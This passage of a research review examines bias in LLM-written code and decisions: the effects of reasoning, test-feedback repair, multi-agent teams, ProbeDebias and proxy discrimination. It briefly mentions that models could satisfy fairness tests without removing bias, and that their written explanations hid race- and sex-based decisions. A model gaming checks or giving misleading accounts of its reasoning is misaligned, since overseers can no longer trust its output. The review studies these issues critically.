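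Their figures for whole groups fit that explanation. Reasoning changed the gap between groups by at most 3.5 percentage points and widened it about as often as it narrowed it, so many of the new differences must have cancelled out. These differences would still be unfair to the individuals affected, but they don't look like a consistent preference for one group.

Reasoning did better in a test of word associations. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) asked models to match words such as "career" and "family" with names such as "Ben" and "Julia". A score of 1 means every match follows the stereotype, and 0 means no overall tendency.

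With reasoning on, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 0.589 to 0.181. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.130, compared with 0.413 for GPT-4.1, but these are different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Scores did not change significantly for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or for Llama 3.3 70B, the only model prompted to reason. This is the opposite of Sun and colleagues' conclusion that prompted reasoning works better than native reasoning.

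*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), a study of gender bias, reports that chain-of-thought prompting has a superficial and unreliable effect. The models' improvements did not carry over to unfamiliar questions, and some models invented context that was not in the question.

None of these three studies involves writing code, and there is little evidence about the code that stronger reasoning models write. Bui and colleagues list reasoning models as a subject for future work. AIDE, one of the agents that Richter and colleagues tested, used OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini alongside two models without native reasoning, but the researchers did not compare its results with reasoning on and off.

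## Experiments that add tests, reviewers or agent roles to the instruction

In the experiments described so far, the model had one attempt at each program, and researchers changed only the prompt or settings. Some of the same researchers also returned failed tests to the model, divided the job among several agents, or rewrote the model's reasoning before it produced any code. Most of these methods reduced bias much more than a general instruction did, though the published figures overstate some of the gains.

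### Returning failed tests to the model

An instruction against bias comes before the code exists, so the model has to anticipate its own mistakes. Test feedback comes afterwards and identifies a mistake in a particular function. Suppose a model has written a function that invites only men with at least three years' experience to an interview. The process then runs as follows:

1. A test program calls the function on a man and a woman who both have five years' experience. The function returns `True` for him and `False` for her.
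2. The test program records that the answer changed with gender and sends this report to the model.
3. The model rewrites the function, ideally without the gender check.
4. The test program runs the same comparisons on the new version.

Huang and colleagues applied this process to the if-else functions from their main experiment, apparently with a single round of correction. They combined the test report with each of their five anti-bias prompts. The table shows the percentage of functions biased on at least one of six attributes.

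| Model | Plain request, no feedback | Feedback and instruction | With one example | With two examples | With "step by step" | With "step by step" and a search for attributes to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2-CodeChat-bison | 17.96 | 5.99 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 4.49 | 6.29 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 60.78 | 26.05 | 19.46 | 8.38 | 22.16 | 7.49 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42.51 | 13.17 | 23.35 | 21.26 | 18.26 | 10.18 |
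| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.05 | 3.89 | 7.49 | 3.59 | 3.29 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 59.88 | 10.48 | 16.47 | 5.99 | 10.48 | 4.79 |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4's score fell from 59.88% to 4.79%, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell to 0.30%, or about one function in 334. All 25 combinations of model and prompt did better than the plain request when feedback was included, whereas nine did worse without it. The list of sensitive attributes can't explain the difference, because it appeared in the prompts with and without feedback. The feedback also identifies which attribute a particular function depends on, such as age.

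Feedback also changed the effect of the second example. Without test results, adding the example raised every model's score, but with them it lowered four models' scores and left PaLM's unchanged. Once the models saw the failed tests, they could apparently correct whatever the second example had led them to write.

With the longest prompt, most of the remaining bias concerned education. For GPT-4, 3.89% of functions were still biased on education, compared with 0.60% on age and 0.30% on gender. A model may keep a degree requirement because it looks like a legitimate qualification.

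Huang and colleagues think the report helps because models have trouble detecting bias in their own code. When they showed GPT-3.5 Turbo its own biased functions without test results, it identified only 19% of the cases of age bias, 39% of gender bias and 13% of education bias. They did not repeat this check with the other models, so this difficulty may not explain why GPT-4 needed the report.

The repairs may also have broken some functions. The researchers compared ten repaired functions with the originals by hand, and three no longer did the same job. With so small a sample, the share among all repaired functions could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

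### Three rounds of dialogue with Solar

Ling and colleagues repeated the cycle three times. Their tool Solar tested each function, identified the attributes that changed its output, and gave this information to the model for the next attempt. GPT-3.5 Turbo's overall score fell from 60.58% to 29.15% after the first round, 15.39% after the second and 8.77% after the third.

That is an 86% reduction. The abstract reports "up to 90%", which presumably comes from one of the other three models. Ling and colleagues published the detailed results for those models separately. Rabbi and colleagues later reported the reduction in the same experiment as up to 65%, which does not match the GPT-3.5 Turbo figures.

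Each round removed about half of the remaining bias. Some of this improvement would occur even if the model ignored the report, because any new attempt has some chance of being unbiased. If the model rewrote only the functions that had failed, and each attempt had the same 60.58% chance of bias as the first, the score would fall to 37%, 22% and 13% over the three rounds. The real scores are only moderately lower. However, this calculation overstates how well blind retrying would work, since some tasks lead to biased code almost every time. To measure what the report contributes, researchers would have to let the model try again without it.

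Both groups scored the repaired functions with the tests that had guided the repair, as did Chen and colleagues with their three-agent loop. A model could therefore satisfy the tests without removing all the bias. When Huang and colleagues checked their method by hand, for example, the test ages went no higher than 65, so a function that treated people over 65 differently could pass. The risk is smaller with Solar, which tries every combination of the listed values, so a function that passes all its tests gives the same answer for every listed race or religion, even if the model saw the tests first.

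Passing the tests doesn't show that a function makes sensible decisions. Ling and colleagues report that correctness improved as bias fell, with Pass@attribute rising from 66.60% to 85.66%. This is weak evidence, because a function gets credit both for using relevant attributes and for ignoring sensitive ones. In a task with two relevant attributes and seven sensitive ones, a function that ignores all nine and approves everybody would score 78%, which is higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo's average with the plain prompt. Deleting a sensitive attribute automatically raises Pass@attribute, so part of the improvement only reflects the fall in bias.

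### Dividing the work among agents

Rabbi and colleagues studied whether a more organised development process would reduce bias without any tests for bias. They used FlowGen, in which copies of a language model play the roles of a software team. A requirement engineer writes down what the program must do, an architect designs it, a developer writes the code, and a tester checks that it works. In the Waterfall version, each agent hands its work to the next in a fixed order. In the Scrum version, the agents first discuss the task, and a fifth agent turns the discussion into a plan. Every agent was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and each team wrote one function for each of the 343 SocialBias-Bench tasks.

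Waterfall scored 24.49% and Scrum 31.33%, although neither team received any instruction about fairness. Rabbi and colleagues compare the Waterfall score with GPT-3.5 Turbo's 60.58% with a plain prompt. But FlowGen's developer agent scored 35.95% working alone, so much of the drop must come from something other than teamwork, perhaps FlowGen's more structured prompts. The full Waterfall team's score was about a third lower than the lone developer's.

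The researchers then added one sentence to the Waterfall agents' prompts: "You should consider fairness to avoid social bias."

| Role that received the sentence | CBS |
|---|---|
| None | 24.49 |
| Architect | 25.00 |
| Requirement engineer (here called "product manager") | 25.42 |
| Developer | 30.54 |
| Tester (here called "QA") | 30.93 |
| All four | 31.06 |

The score was worse when every agent received the sentence (31.06%) than when none did (24.49%). Rabbi and colleagues suggest that each agent left the problem to the others. Their figures don't fit this explanation well, because the score was almost as bad when only the developer received the sentence. The published percentages imply 91 biased functions in both cases. Perhaps a vague request for fairness leads GPT-3.5 Turbo to write more biased rules, as it did in the same researchers' single-prompt experiments. The rise could also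 be chance. Each team attempted each task only once, and a standard test on the implied counts gives *p* ≈ 0.08.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of diffuse responsibility. They analysed transcripts of Anthropic models and found that agents in teams checked less for safety problems and more often ignored those they found. Appointing a safety lead and giving the team a written safety specification most reliably brought teams back to the behaviour of a single agent. In the Waterfall team, by contrast, giving the fairness sentence to only one role did not reduce bias, whichever role received it.

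Removing roles had larger effects. The last column of this table gives the number of biased functions that the published percentages imply.

| Waterfall team | CBS | Functions that ran | Biased functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four roles | 24.49 | 86% | 72 |
| No tester | 20.78 | 74% | 53 |
| No architect or tester | 33.07 | 74% | 84 |
| No requirement engineer or tester | 36.97 | 62% | 78 |
| Developer only | 35.95 | 97% | 119 |

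Rabbi and colleagues conclude that the requirement engineer matters most, and in one summary they attribute the 36.97% to removing that role alone. But they had also removed the tester, so the correct baseline is the team that lacked only a tester. From that baseline, removing the requirement engineer raised the score by 16 points and removing the architect raised it by 12.

The difference between the two roles is too small to rank them from a single run. The difference also depends on the denominator, because the score leaves out functions that don't run. The team without a requirement engineer wrote fewer biased functions than the team without an architect, but many more of its functions failed to run. The results do suggest that planning helps. Rabbi and colleagues' explanation, that the planning agents settle which attributes matter before the developer writes any code, is plausible.

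### The Fairness Monitor Agent

Rabbi and colleagues made this choice of attributes an explicit step in their Fairness Monitor Agent, a group of agents that works alongside an ordinary developer agent.

Before any code is written, one agent reads the task description and sorts the attributes into required and restricted lists. It restricts any attribute that the task doesn't clearly require. Rabbi and colleagues chose this default because a wrongly restricted attribute is easier to notice than a wrongly permitted one. If the first agent wrongly restricts income, a function for awarding benefits will lack a rule that it obviously needs, and a later agent can restore it. But if the first agent wrongly permits religion, the function will run normally and the discrimination may go unnoticed.

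The developer receives both lists and writes the function. One reviewer checks that the function works, without considering fairness. Another, the fairness reviewer, reports any restricted attributes the code uses and any required ones it lacks. A repair agent then rewrites the whole function to fix these faults. The cycle repeats for up to three rounds, ending sooner if the fairness reviewer finds nothing wrong.

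With GPT-3.5 Turbo in every role, the bias score fell from 48.40% before the first review to 27.99%, 21.87% and 16.91% after the three rounds, a relative reduction of 65.1%. Pass@attribute rose from 75.80% to 83.97%. Rabbi and colleagues call this an improvement in correctness, but here too the measure rises automatically when a sensitive attribute disappears.

Rabbi and colleagues describe the starting figure of 48.40% inconsistently. In the abstract, they present it as the score of a developer agent alone, but in the discussion they say it already includes the benefit of the sorted lists. If the discussion is right, the 65.1% reduction comes only from review and repair, and nearly half of the developer's functions were biased even though it had a list of attributes to avoid. FlowGen's lone developer did better without such a list, scoring 35.95%. The final score of 16.91% is also not clearly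 better than the 20.78% of the Waterfall team without a tester, since chance could explain the difference.

Bias on employment status fell only from 22.16% to 16.62%, while bias on every other attribute ended below 4%. These percentages imply that 57 of the 58 functions that were still biased depended on employment status. Employment-status bias was also the most persistent in the dialogue with Solar, at 7.72% after three rounds. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that the reviewing agent may accept employment status as relevant because it is closely connected with income. This is more convincing than their other explanation, that the bias is implicit and therefore hard to find by reading the code. The tests change only the employment-status field, so the answer can change only if the code reads that field.

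Unlike the models in the feedback experiments, these agents do not receive the results of the tests that score their code. The score is therefore an independent check on the repairs, and the method can work where nobody has written fairness tests. But SocialBias-Bench tasks suit the method unusually well because they list only demographic attributes and attributes relevant to the decision, so a rule that restricts every attribute not required is nearly always correct. A real database has many columns that are neither essential nor sensitive, and the same rule could discard useful information. Rabbi and colleagues tested the system only with GPT-3.5 Turbo and only once per task.

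### Rewriting the reasoning before the code

ProbeDebias, the repair method by Sun and colleagues, checks for bias in the reasoning that a model writes before its code. It adds the sentence "Note that this reasoning contains bias based on sensitive attributes." to the end of the reasoning and measures how easily the model predicts it. The sentence should be easier to predict after reasoning that gives men an extra point than after reasoning that considers only skills and experience.

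The measure is the average prediction loss over the *m* tokens of the sentence, *q*₁ to *q*ₘ:

loss = −(1/*m*) × Σ log *p*(*q*ₜ | reasoning, earlier tokens of the sentence)

The loss is about 0.7 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and about 3 if it gives every token a probability of 0.05. ProbeDebias classifies the reasoning as biased when the loss falls below a threshold. Sun and colleagues train a small add-on to the model to separate biased from unbiased reasoning more clearly, using examples that GPT-5.1 had labelled as one or the other.

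When the detector finds bias, a larger model, Qwen3-Max, rewrites the reasoning. It removes any step that adjusts the decision because of a sensitive attribute and shortens the rest. The original model then writes its code from the new version. If the detector finds no bias, the reasoning and code stay as they are.

Sun and colleagues trained the detector on reasoning from four models and tested it on reasoning from five others. Its F1 score was 87.76%. The best alternative, a fine-tuned version of the code model CodeGen, scored 83.22%, and a keyword search scored 68.86%. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5.1's labels, which were not fully reliable.

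ProbeDebias lowered the average bias rate across the five test models from 0.56 to 0.09, which Sun and colleagues report as an 83.73% reduction. Code quality barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.76, so broken functions probably don't explain the drop in bias. Two comparison prompts from Huang and colleagues, one few-shot and one chain-of-thought, left the bias rate at about 0.2 and reduced code quality more.

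The advantage of ProbeDebias over the chain-of-thought prompt depended on the model. For Qwen3 8B, both methods gave a bias rate of 0.07, and for Qwen3 14B the rates were 0.08 with ProbeDebias and 0.10 with the prompt. ProbeDebias did much better on models that had responded less to the prompt, such as Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, where the rate was 0.09 with ProbeDebias and 0.34 with the prompt. A detector and a second model seem to add little when the first model already follows a clear instruction.

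Sun and colleagues also tested the two parts of the rewriting separately on Qwen2.5 Coder 7B. Removing biased steps alone lowered the bias rate from 0.584 to 0.265, summarising the reasoning alone lowered it to 0.299, and doing both lowered it to 0.091. They suggest that a summary removes repetitive reasoning that amplifies bias. But Qwen3-Max, which wrote the summaries, is far more capable than the 7B model and may leave out biased steps without being instructed to. Having the smaller model summarise its own reasoning would test this.

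ProbeDebias also guides the repair without using results from the tool that scores the finished code. However, Sun and colleagues trained the detector on reasoning about the same set of tasks they used for the main evaluation. On 32 tasks from SocialBias-Bench, which involve unfamiliar decisions and attributes such as religion, most of the benefit disappeared. The share of biased programs written by Qwen2.5 Coder 7B fell only from 60.0% to 54.4%. With 320 programs, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

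### Agents that build whole pipelines

AIDE and MLZero, the two agents in the skin-cancer experiment by Richter and colleagues, already test and revise their own pipelines, but they use the classifier's overall predictive performance to guide those revisions. An agent can therefore be told to "Be fair towards skin tone" without ever receiving feedback on whether its classifier is fair. This may help explain why more detailed instructions changed AIDE's code without making its classifiers fairer, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

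The expert-written pipelines used for comparison did account for fairness during training. They selected which version of the classifier to keep based on both its overall AUC and the difference in AUC between skin-tone groups. One of them, trained on data without duplicate and noisy images, was much fairer than any agent's pipeline. The cleaner data may have contributed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the selection method.

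More computation did not make up for the missing feedback. MLZero used about 86 million tokens to AIDE's 6 million, but its classifiers were less accurate and less fair. When the prompt asked for fairness without defining it, MLZero weighted malignant and benign images differently regardless of skin tone, which does not address the difference between skin-tone groups. Richter and colleagues scored every classifier on 656 separate images, balanced between light and dark skin, so the agents could not have tuned their pipelines to the scoring data.

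*LLM-based Code Evaluation for Fairness*, a benchmark from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, evaluates an agent's intentions separately from its results. Agents receive well-known datasets and a goal, such as reducing the disparity between groups while keeping accuracy high. The benchmark runs the agent's scripts to measure the trained model's accuracy and fairness. A language model and an automatic code checker assess the code, and the language model also grades the agent's reasoning.

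The agents submitted a final answer in only 51.4% to 86.2% of attempts, depending on the task, and they rarely beat a naive baseline. Some tasks measured disparate impact, the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, where 1 means the rates are equal. On these tasks, accuracy was fairly consistent across runs, but disparate impact varied widely. The agents came close to the best known results in many runs on German Credit, but did not on the Adult data.

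The three assessments also show where the agents went wrong. Some included a fairness technique but measured only overall accuracy, so they couldn't tell whether it had worked. Others chose a fairness measure that was incompatible with the task. Others identified a suitable technique in their reasoning but left it out of the code. In one case the reverse happened, and the code used two fairness measures although the plan had named none. Reading an agent's plan is therefore a poor substitute for checking and running its code.

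## Why explicit instructions fail to remove bias

A model can use test results to improve a biased function even if nobody knows why it wrote the function that way. An instruction in the prompt provides no such feedback, so improving the instruction depends on knowing why it failed. Listing sensitive attributes in the prompt should help if the model doesn't identify "city" as sensitive, but it may not be enough if the model does and keeps the column because it predicts well.

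The failure of explicit instructions to remove bias has at least five possible causes. Most of the evidence is indirect, because the coding studies mainly compare finished programs, and different causes can lead to the same program. Bui and colleagues, whose experiments supply much of this evidence, leave identifying the causes to future work.

| Possible cause | Main evidence | How well supported |
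|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't apply the word "sensitive" to the attribute | Naming attributes works much better than banning "sensitive" ones | Well supported for larger models |
| The model recognises the attribute as sensitive but uses it anyway | Models can spot sensitive attributes in finished code | Possible, but not tested while a model writes |
| The model keeps whatever helps prediction | Models drop irrelevant columns and keep sensitive ones | Plausible, but the prompt asked for useful columns |
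| Stereotypes from training outweigh the instruction | Models that pass fairness tests still make stereotyped word associations | Weak for code |
| Small models follow instructions poorly | One small model mostly ignored a list of attributes | True of that model, but size may not be the reason |

More than one of these causes may be at work in the same model.

### Failing to apply the word "sensitive"

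The best evidence for this explanation is that naming the attributes works better than a general instruction. In the pipeline experiments, a general instruction against bias did almost nothing and a ban on sensitive attributes helped, but three larger models almost entirely stopped using the attributes when the instruction listed them. GPT-4o also stopped showing measurable bias on an attribute when Chen and colleagues named it.

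Reasoning also seems to affect some biases more than others. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason about which attributes to avoid, bias on sex fell sharply but bias on age remained. Apsel and Jones found a similar pattern using a word-association test that Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. Reasoning significantly changed the scores for ten of 15 stereotypes. It affected the associations between race and guilt and between gender and career most, and barely affected those about skin tone or body weight. Apsel and Jones suggest that this is because words like "dark" and "thin" also have common meanings unrelated to people. If so, reasoning may help mainly when a model can tell that a stereotype is involved.

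Listing the sensitive attributes in the prompt could work for two reasons. The model may not classify "region" as sensitive, or it may be able to do so but not check the columns against the ban while it writes code. Naming the attributes solves both problems, so its success doesn't show which one the model had. A prompt that defined sensitive attributes without naming any would help to show this. Bui and colleagues wrote such a definition, based on legally protected status, but used it only when asking models to judge finished code. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a definition together with a named attribute.

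*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues for a related mechanism, in which alignment, the training meant to make models behave according to human values, can increase implicit bias by reducing a model's awareness of race. A model might then fail to recognize that race is relevant and so not guard against bias. The paper is about stereotyping in general, and a column labelled "race" makes the attribute explicit, so the mechanism may apply better to less obvious attributes.

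### Recognising an attribute and using it anyway

Bui and colleagues tested whether models can recognise the use of sensitive attributes in code. They assembled 280 conditional statements and 280 machine-learning pipelines. Half of each set was biased, made up of examples from their main experiment that used at least two sensitive attributes. To get enough unbiased examples, they removed the sensitive attributes from the prompts and had the models write new code.

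The models then had to say whether each piece of code used a sensitive attribute. Bui and colleagues tried three prompts:

- The simplest told the model to answer yes only if the code used sensitive attributes in its decision logic.
- The second added a definition of sensitive attributes.
- The third added examples, including "race", "age" and "sex".

Average accuracy on the two kinds of code differed by less than 1.2 percentage points. Bui and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't give the values. They describe detection as "relatively straightforward given the right prompting strategy", which suggests that the wording of the question mattered.

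The small difference in accuracy is evidence against the idea that pipelines are more biased because sensitive attributes are harder to notice in a list of columns than in an if-statement. If they were harder to notice, accuracy should have been lower for pipelines. Bui and colleagues go further and conclude that models write biased pipelines despite being aware of sensitive attributes.

The test was too easy to support that conclusion. The prompts for the unbiased code contained no sensitive attributes, so a search for the names of those attributes could have separated most of the biased examples from the unbiased ones. The test also had no deliberately difficult cases, such as a pipeline that loads "race" and then drops it.

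Requiring two sensitive attributes made the biased examples easier to spot. In all seven datasets, any two sensitive attributes include at least one of race, sex and age, so a model that didn't treat "city", "region" or "foreigners" as sensitive could still have answered every question correctly. A model that didn't treat age as sensitive would have failed only when age appeared with "city" or "region" and without sex. The test would therefore barely have detected GPT-4o's weakness on age.

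Even a perfect score on the detection test would not show that a model recognises sensitive attributes while writing code. The test question directs the model to one property of a finished program. When the model writes a pipeline, it has to check each column for that property without being asked, while also choosing settings for the predictor and following formatting rules. It produces the code one token at a time, and after several column names from the prompt, another one is a likely continuation. People similarly make spelling mistakes that they could easily correct in someone else's text.

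Whether a model recognizes its own bias afterward also depends on how it is asked. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, when questioned about its own stereotyped word associations, immediately pointed out the bias. But when Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to moderate its own responses, it largely failed to find the bias in them. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo missed most of the bias in the functions it had written.

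There is little direct evidence that models identify an attribute as sensitive and then use it anyway. In one example from Sun, Chen and colleagues, a model's reasoning included a warning against bias, but its code still awarded points by sex and race, possibly to help disadvantaged groups. A better experiment would have the model sort the columns into permitted and sensitive ones immediately before it writes the code. If the model listed race as sensitive and then used it in the code, a failure to identify race as sensitive could not be the reason.

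### Choosing attributes because they are useful

Bui and colleagues give an example in which Llama 3.3 70B uses sensitive attributes despite a ban on them and a request to think step by step. The task was to predict local crime rates. The model's code includes "race" and "foreigners" but leaves out favourite colour and favourite prime number, which the accompanying explanation attributes to "their potential lack of relevance to the prediction task".

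The code uses 12 of the 15 columns offered in the task. Three of the 15 were irrelevant, and Llama apparently left out only those. It seems to have selected every column that would help, regardless of whether it was allowed to use them.

In both pipelines and conditional statements, models dropped irrelevant attributes much more often than sensitive ones. Bui and colleagues call the use of sensitive attributes "a deliberate choice rather than an inability to filter information". The results show that the models can filter information, but not that they use sensitive attributes deliberately. A model that selected columns only by relevance would produce the same pattern without checking whether using race was permissible.

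Llama's explanation is weak evidence of how it chose the columns. It begins "This code defines a function", so it reads more like a description of a program than reasoning about what to include. It may be a justification for a choice Llama had already made. The comment about relevance may just reflect the prompt's rule to use only "useful" attributes.

The results with named attributes also show that usefulness can't fully explain why models use sensitive attributes. Race is just as useful for prediction after a prompt bans it by name, yet the three larger models almost stopped using attributes that the prompt listed. Usefulness seems to determine what these models use only when the ban is vague. A model that hasn't classified a column as sensitive has little except relevance to base its choice on.

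No experiment has tested this explanation directly. Researchers could do so by removing the rule about useful attributes and by telling the model that a sensitive attribute has no relationship to the outcome in the data. If the model keeps such attributes mainly for their usefulness, it should then drop them even without a fairness instruction.

### Stereotypes that survive fairness training

A model may behave fairly when a question is obviously about discrimination but still rely on stereotypes when it isn't. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. They used an existing test with questions such as which of two people didn't work hard enough, and GPT-4 correctly replied 98% of the time that it lacked the information to answer. It also treated groups almost equally in a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions.

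In the word-association test, however, the models showed stereotyped associations on 19 of 21 topics. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight positive words, such as "joyful", to "white" and all eight negative words, such as "awful", to "black".

Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions related to these associations. For example, GPT-4 had to assign a married couple, Julia and Ben, to lead two workshops, one on weddings and one on management. It was more likely to give Ben the management workshop. As with the associations, the decisions were biased on 19 of 21 topics, though less strongly.

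GPT-4's associations helped predict its decisions. A one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, so a 50% chance at a score of 0 would rise to about 73% at the maximum score of 1. But GPT-4 completed both tasks in a single prompt, so it may partly have been staying consistent with its first answer. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that the decisions closely resembled the word test and may not represent real use.

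These results carry over poorly to code, because the word test forces the model to connect every word with a group. Programming requests rarely do this, since a function can ignore sex. Most functions also assess one person at a time, and GPT-4 was less biased when Bai and colleagues asked about one person instead of a pair. For example, the yes-to-no ratio for whether female students should study science was 91%, and for the humanities it was 100%.

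The direction of the bias doesn't match the stereotypes either. GPT-3.5 Turbo associated "black" with negative words, yet in experiments by Rabbi and colleagues, the functions it wrote with the plain prompt selected Black people more often than others. Du and colleagues found that GPT models gave women extra points. Stereotypes could still affect if-else rules in some tasks, but they can't explain these results in any simple way.

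A model can write a discriminatory pipeline without relying on a stereotype. It can put "race" in a list of columns without associating any race with crime. It may have learned only that code for this kind of prediction usually includes such columns, perhaps from published examples that use the same datasets. The coding studies do not test this explanation.

Model size and reasoning also affect bias in word associations and bias in code differently. Bai and colleagues found stronger word associations in larger models, but in the coding experiments by Bui and colleagues, the smallest Qwen2.5 model was the most biased. When Apsel and Jones asked Llama 3.3 70B to reason, its word-association score barely changed. A similar request, added to a general instruction against bias, lowered the same model's pipeline score by 18 points. The prompts differed, but the comparison gives little reason to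 treat word associations as a measure of bias in code.

Apsel and Jones also tested associations that have nothing to do with social groups. The word "cause", for instance, is neutral but often appears near words like "damage". Reasoning did not reduce these associations as it had reduced social ones in some models. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. Instead, it may let a model apply what it has learned about avoiding stereotypes, provided the model recognises one.

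### Small models and poor instruction-following

CodeGemma 7B is the clearest case of a model not following a precise instruction. It mostly kept using the attributes that the prompt's list banned. The model can't have failed because it didn't recognize which attributes were "sensitive", since the prompt named them. Bui and colleagues suggest that the model's small size was responsible.

Other results make size a doubtful explanation. Qwen3 8B is only slightly larger, but its bias rate fell from 0.64 to 0.07 when Sun, Chen and colleagues added a chain-of-thought prompt against bias. However, they used easier if-else tasks. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, responded to the ban on sensitive attributes about as well as Llama 3.3 70B did. The ban had almost no effect on DeepSeek Coder, which has 33 billion parameters.

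CodeGemma's age or its specialisation in code could explain its failure instead. Researchers could check for a general problem with following instructions by telling CodeGemma to leave out a harmless column, such as population. If it kept that column too, its failure would have little to do with fairness.

### Decisions that models make without writing code

Instructions against bias have also had mixed results when the model itself makes the decision. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes experiments from 2023 in which such instructions worked well. In one experiment, which used 116 short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, asking the model to ignore race, gender and age greatly reduced bias. Karvonen and Marks then tested such instructions in more realistic hiring tasks, giving models real résumés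 for IT jobs and changing only the applicant's name and pronouns to indicate race and sex.

Researchers tested four instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a long statement about equal opportunity. All four named race and gender, and one prohibited discrimination in favour of disadvantaged groups as well as against them. In simple tasks, the measured bias was close to zero, but when the prompt included a description of Meta and its company culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black applicants for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white applicants with the same résumés.

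Asking for one or two sentences of reasoning removed the racial bias in the Meta task, but the bias returned when the prompt limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates. When the added context caused bias, it favoured Black and female applicants, which is another case of bias opposite to the stereotypes in the word-association test. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the bias, but it remained after they deleted those statements.

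Naming race and gender in the instructions was therefore not enough, although naming attributes worked well for pipelines. This is probably because a model writing code can obey by leaving out a column, so the program can't read it, while a model judging a résumé still sees the applicant's name even when told to ignore it.

An instruction about results for whole groups is harder still to follow. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues had models predict outcomes such as income directly from descriptions of people. In one of their examples, the instruction is to give women and men the favourable label with equal probability, but the rates are 23% for women and 35% for men. A model that assesses one person at a time has no access to these rates. The researchers therefore had a language model revise the instruction over 100 rounds,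 using the measured rates as feedback, and they report that this made results more equal.

The models' explanations did not reliably show why they made biased decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or sex changed, and found that its reasoning never mentioned either. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams" because her government experience was transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mainly in government. Llama's comment about irrelevant columns could be a similar justification after the fact.

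Karvonen and Marks found better evidence of the cause by changing the models' internal activity. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. By comparing activations for Black and white people, the researchers found a direction that distinguishes the two groups. They then adjusted each activation *v* as follows:

*v′* = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *u* is the direction associated with race, *v*·*u* measures how far the activation lies along it, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. The adjustment moves every activation to the midpoint along that direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. They made the same adjustment for gender.

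Changing the internal representation of race and gender in four open-weight models usually reduced bias to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Because the change altered the models' decisions, it is stronger evidence of what caused the bias than their written explanations.

A similar experiment on code could test whether stereotypes affect the rules in if-else functions. It might be less informative for pipelines, because the direction captures the difference between Black and white people rather than the idea of race. A model could lose the distinction between the two groups and still copy the word "race" into a list of columns.

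## Whether leaving the attribute out makes the code fair

When a prompt lists the sensitive attributes, some models leave them out of the code almost entirely. By most of the measures in these studies, the resulting program is unbiased. But a lending program can ignore race and still reject most applicants from one racial group. The Code Bias Score would not reveal this, because it doesn't compare approval rates across groups.

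### How a proxy can widen a gap

Suppose a bank has 100 past applicants from group A and 100 from group B. It approved 70% of group A and 40% of group B. The applicants live in two districts, and each group's approval rate was the same in both districts.

| District | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Past approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 56 + 8 = 64 | 0.64 |
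| 2 | 20 | 80 | 14 + 32 = 46 | 0.46 |

The bank trains a predictor on these decisions. To avoid discrimination, it removes the group column, which leaves only the district. The predictor's best estimate for each applicant is the average for their district, 0.64 or 0.46. If the bank approves everyone who scores above 0.5, it accepts all of district 1 and rejects all of district 2. It then approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, which widens the gap from 30 points to 60. Researchers would still count the program as unbiased, whether they read the code or tested it by changing each applicant's group.

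Much of the gap comes from the cutoff, which turns a moderate difference in scores into certain approval or certain rejection. If the bank instead approved each applicant with a probability equal to their score, the gap would shrink to about 11 points.

Keeping the group column would have been worse. The predictor would have scored everyone in group A at 0.7 and everyone in group B at 0.4, so the same cutoff would have separated the groups completely.

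| Method of decision | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's past decisions | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| Predictor sees district, cutoff of 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| Predictor sees district, lottery | 60.4% | 49.6% | 10.8 |
| Predictor sees group, cutoff of 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 100 |

So removing the column helps in this example, but with a cutoff the gap is still twice as large as in the bank's past decisions.

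### Arguments for and against omission

Code that leaves out race treats two applicants who differ only in race the same way, and the omission is easy to check. Kusner and colleagues grant that this standard has a "compelling simplicity". They object that the remaining inputs can contain the same discriminatory information, sometimes in ways that are not obvious at first, and that judging how those inputs relate to the protected attribute takes expert knowledge. The check therefore covers only the attributes someone listed.

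If the crime predictor that Llama 3.3 70B wrote for Bui and colleagues had left out "race" and "foreigners", it would have scored zero for bias. It would still have used each community's median income, poverty rate and level of home ownership, all of which may carry information about the community's racial make-up. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure discrimination through proxies such as these.

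A user could ban the proxies too, and the list that Bui and colleagues tested includes "city" and "region". But it is hard to decide which inputs to ban. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) points out that even reasonable inputs such as study time or earlier health care can depend on protected attributes. Banning everything related to race could leave a predictor with very little information to use.

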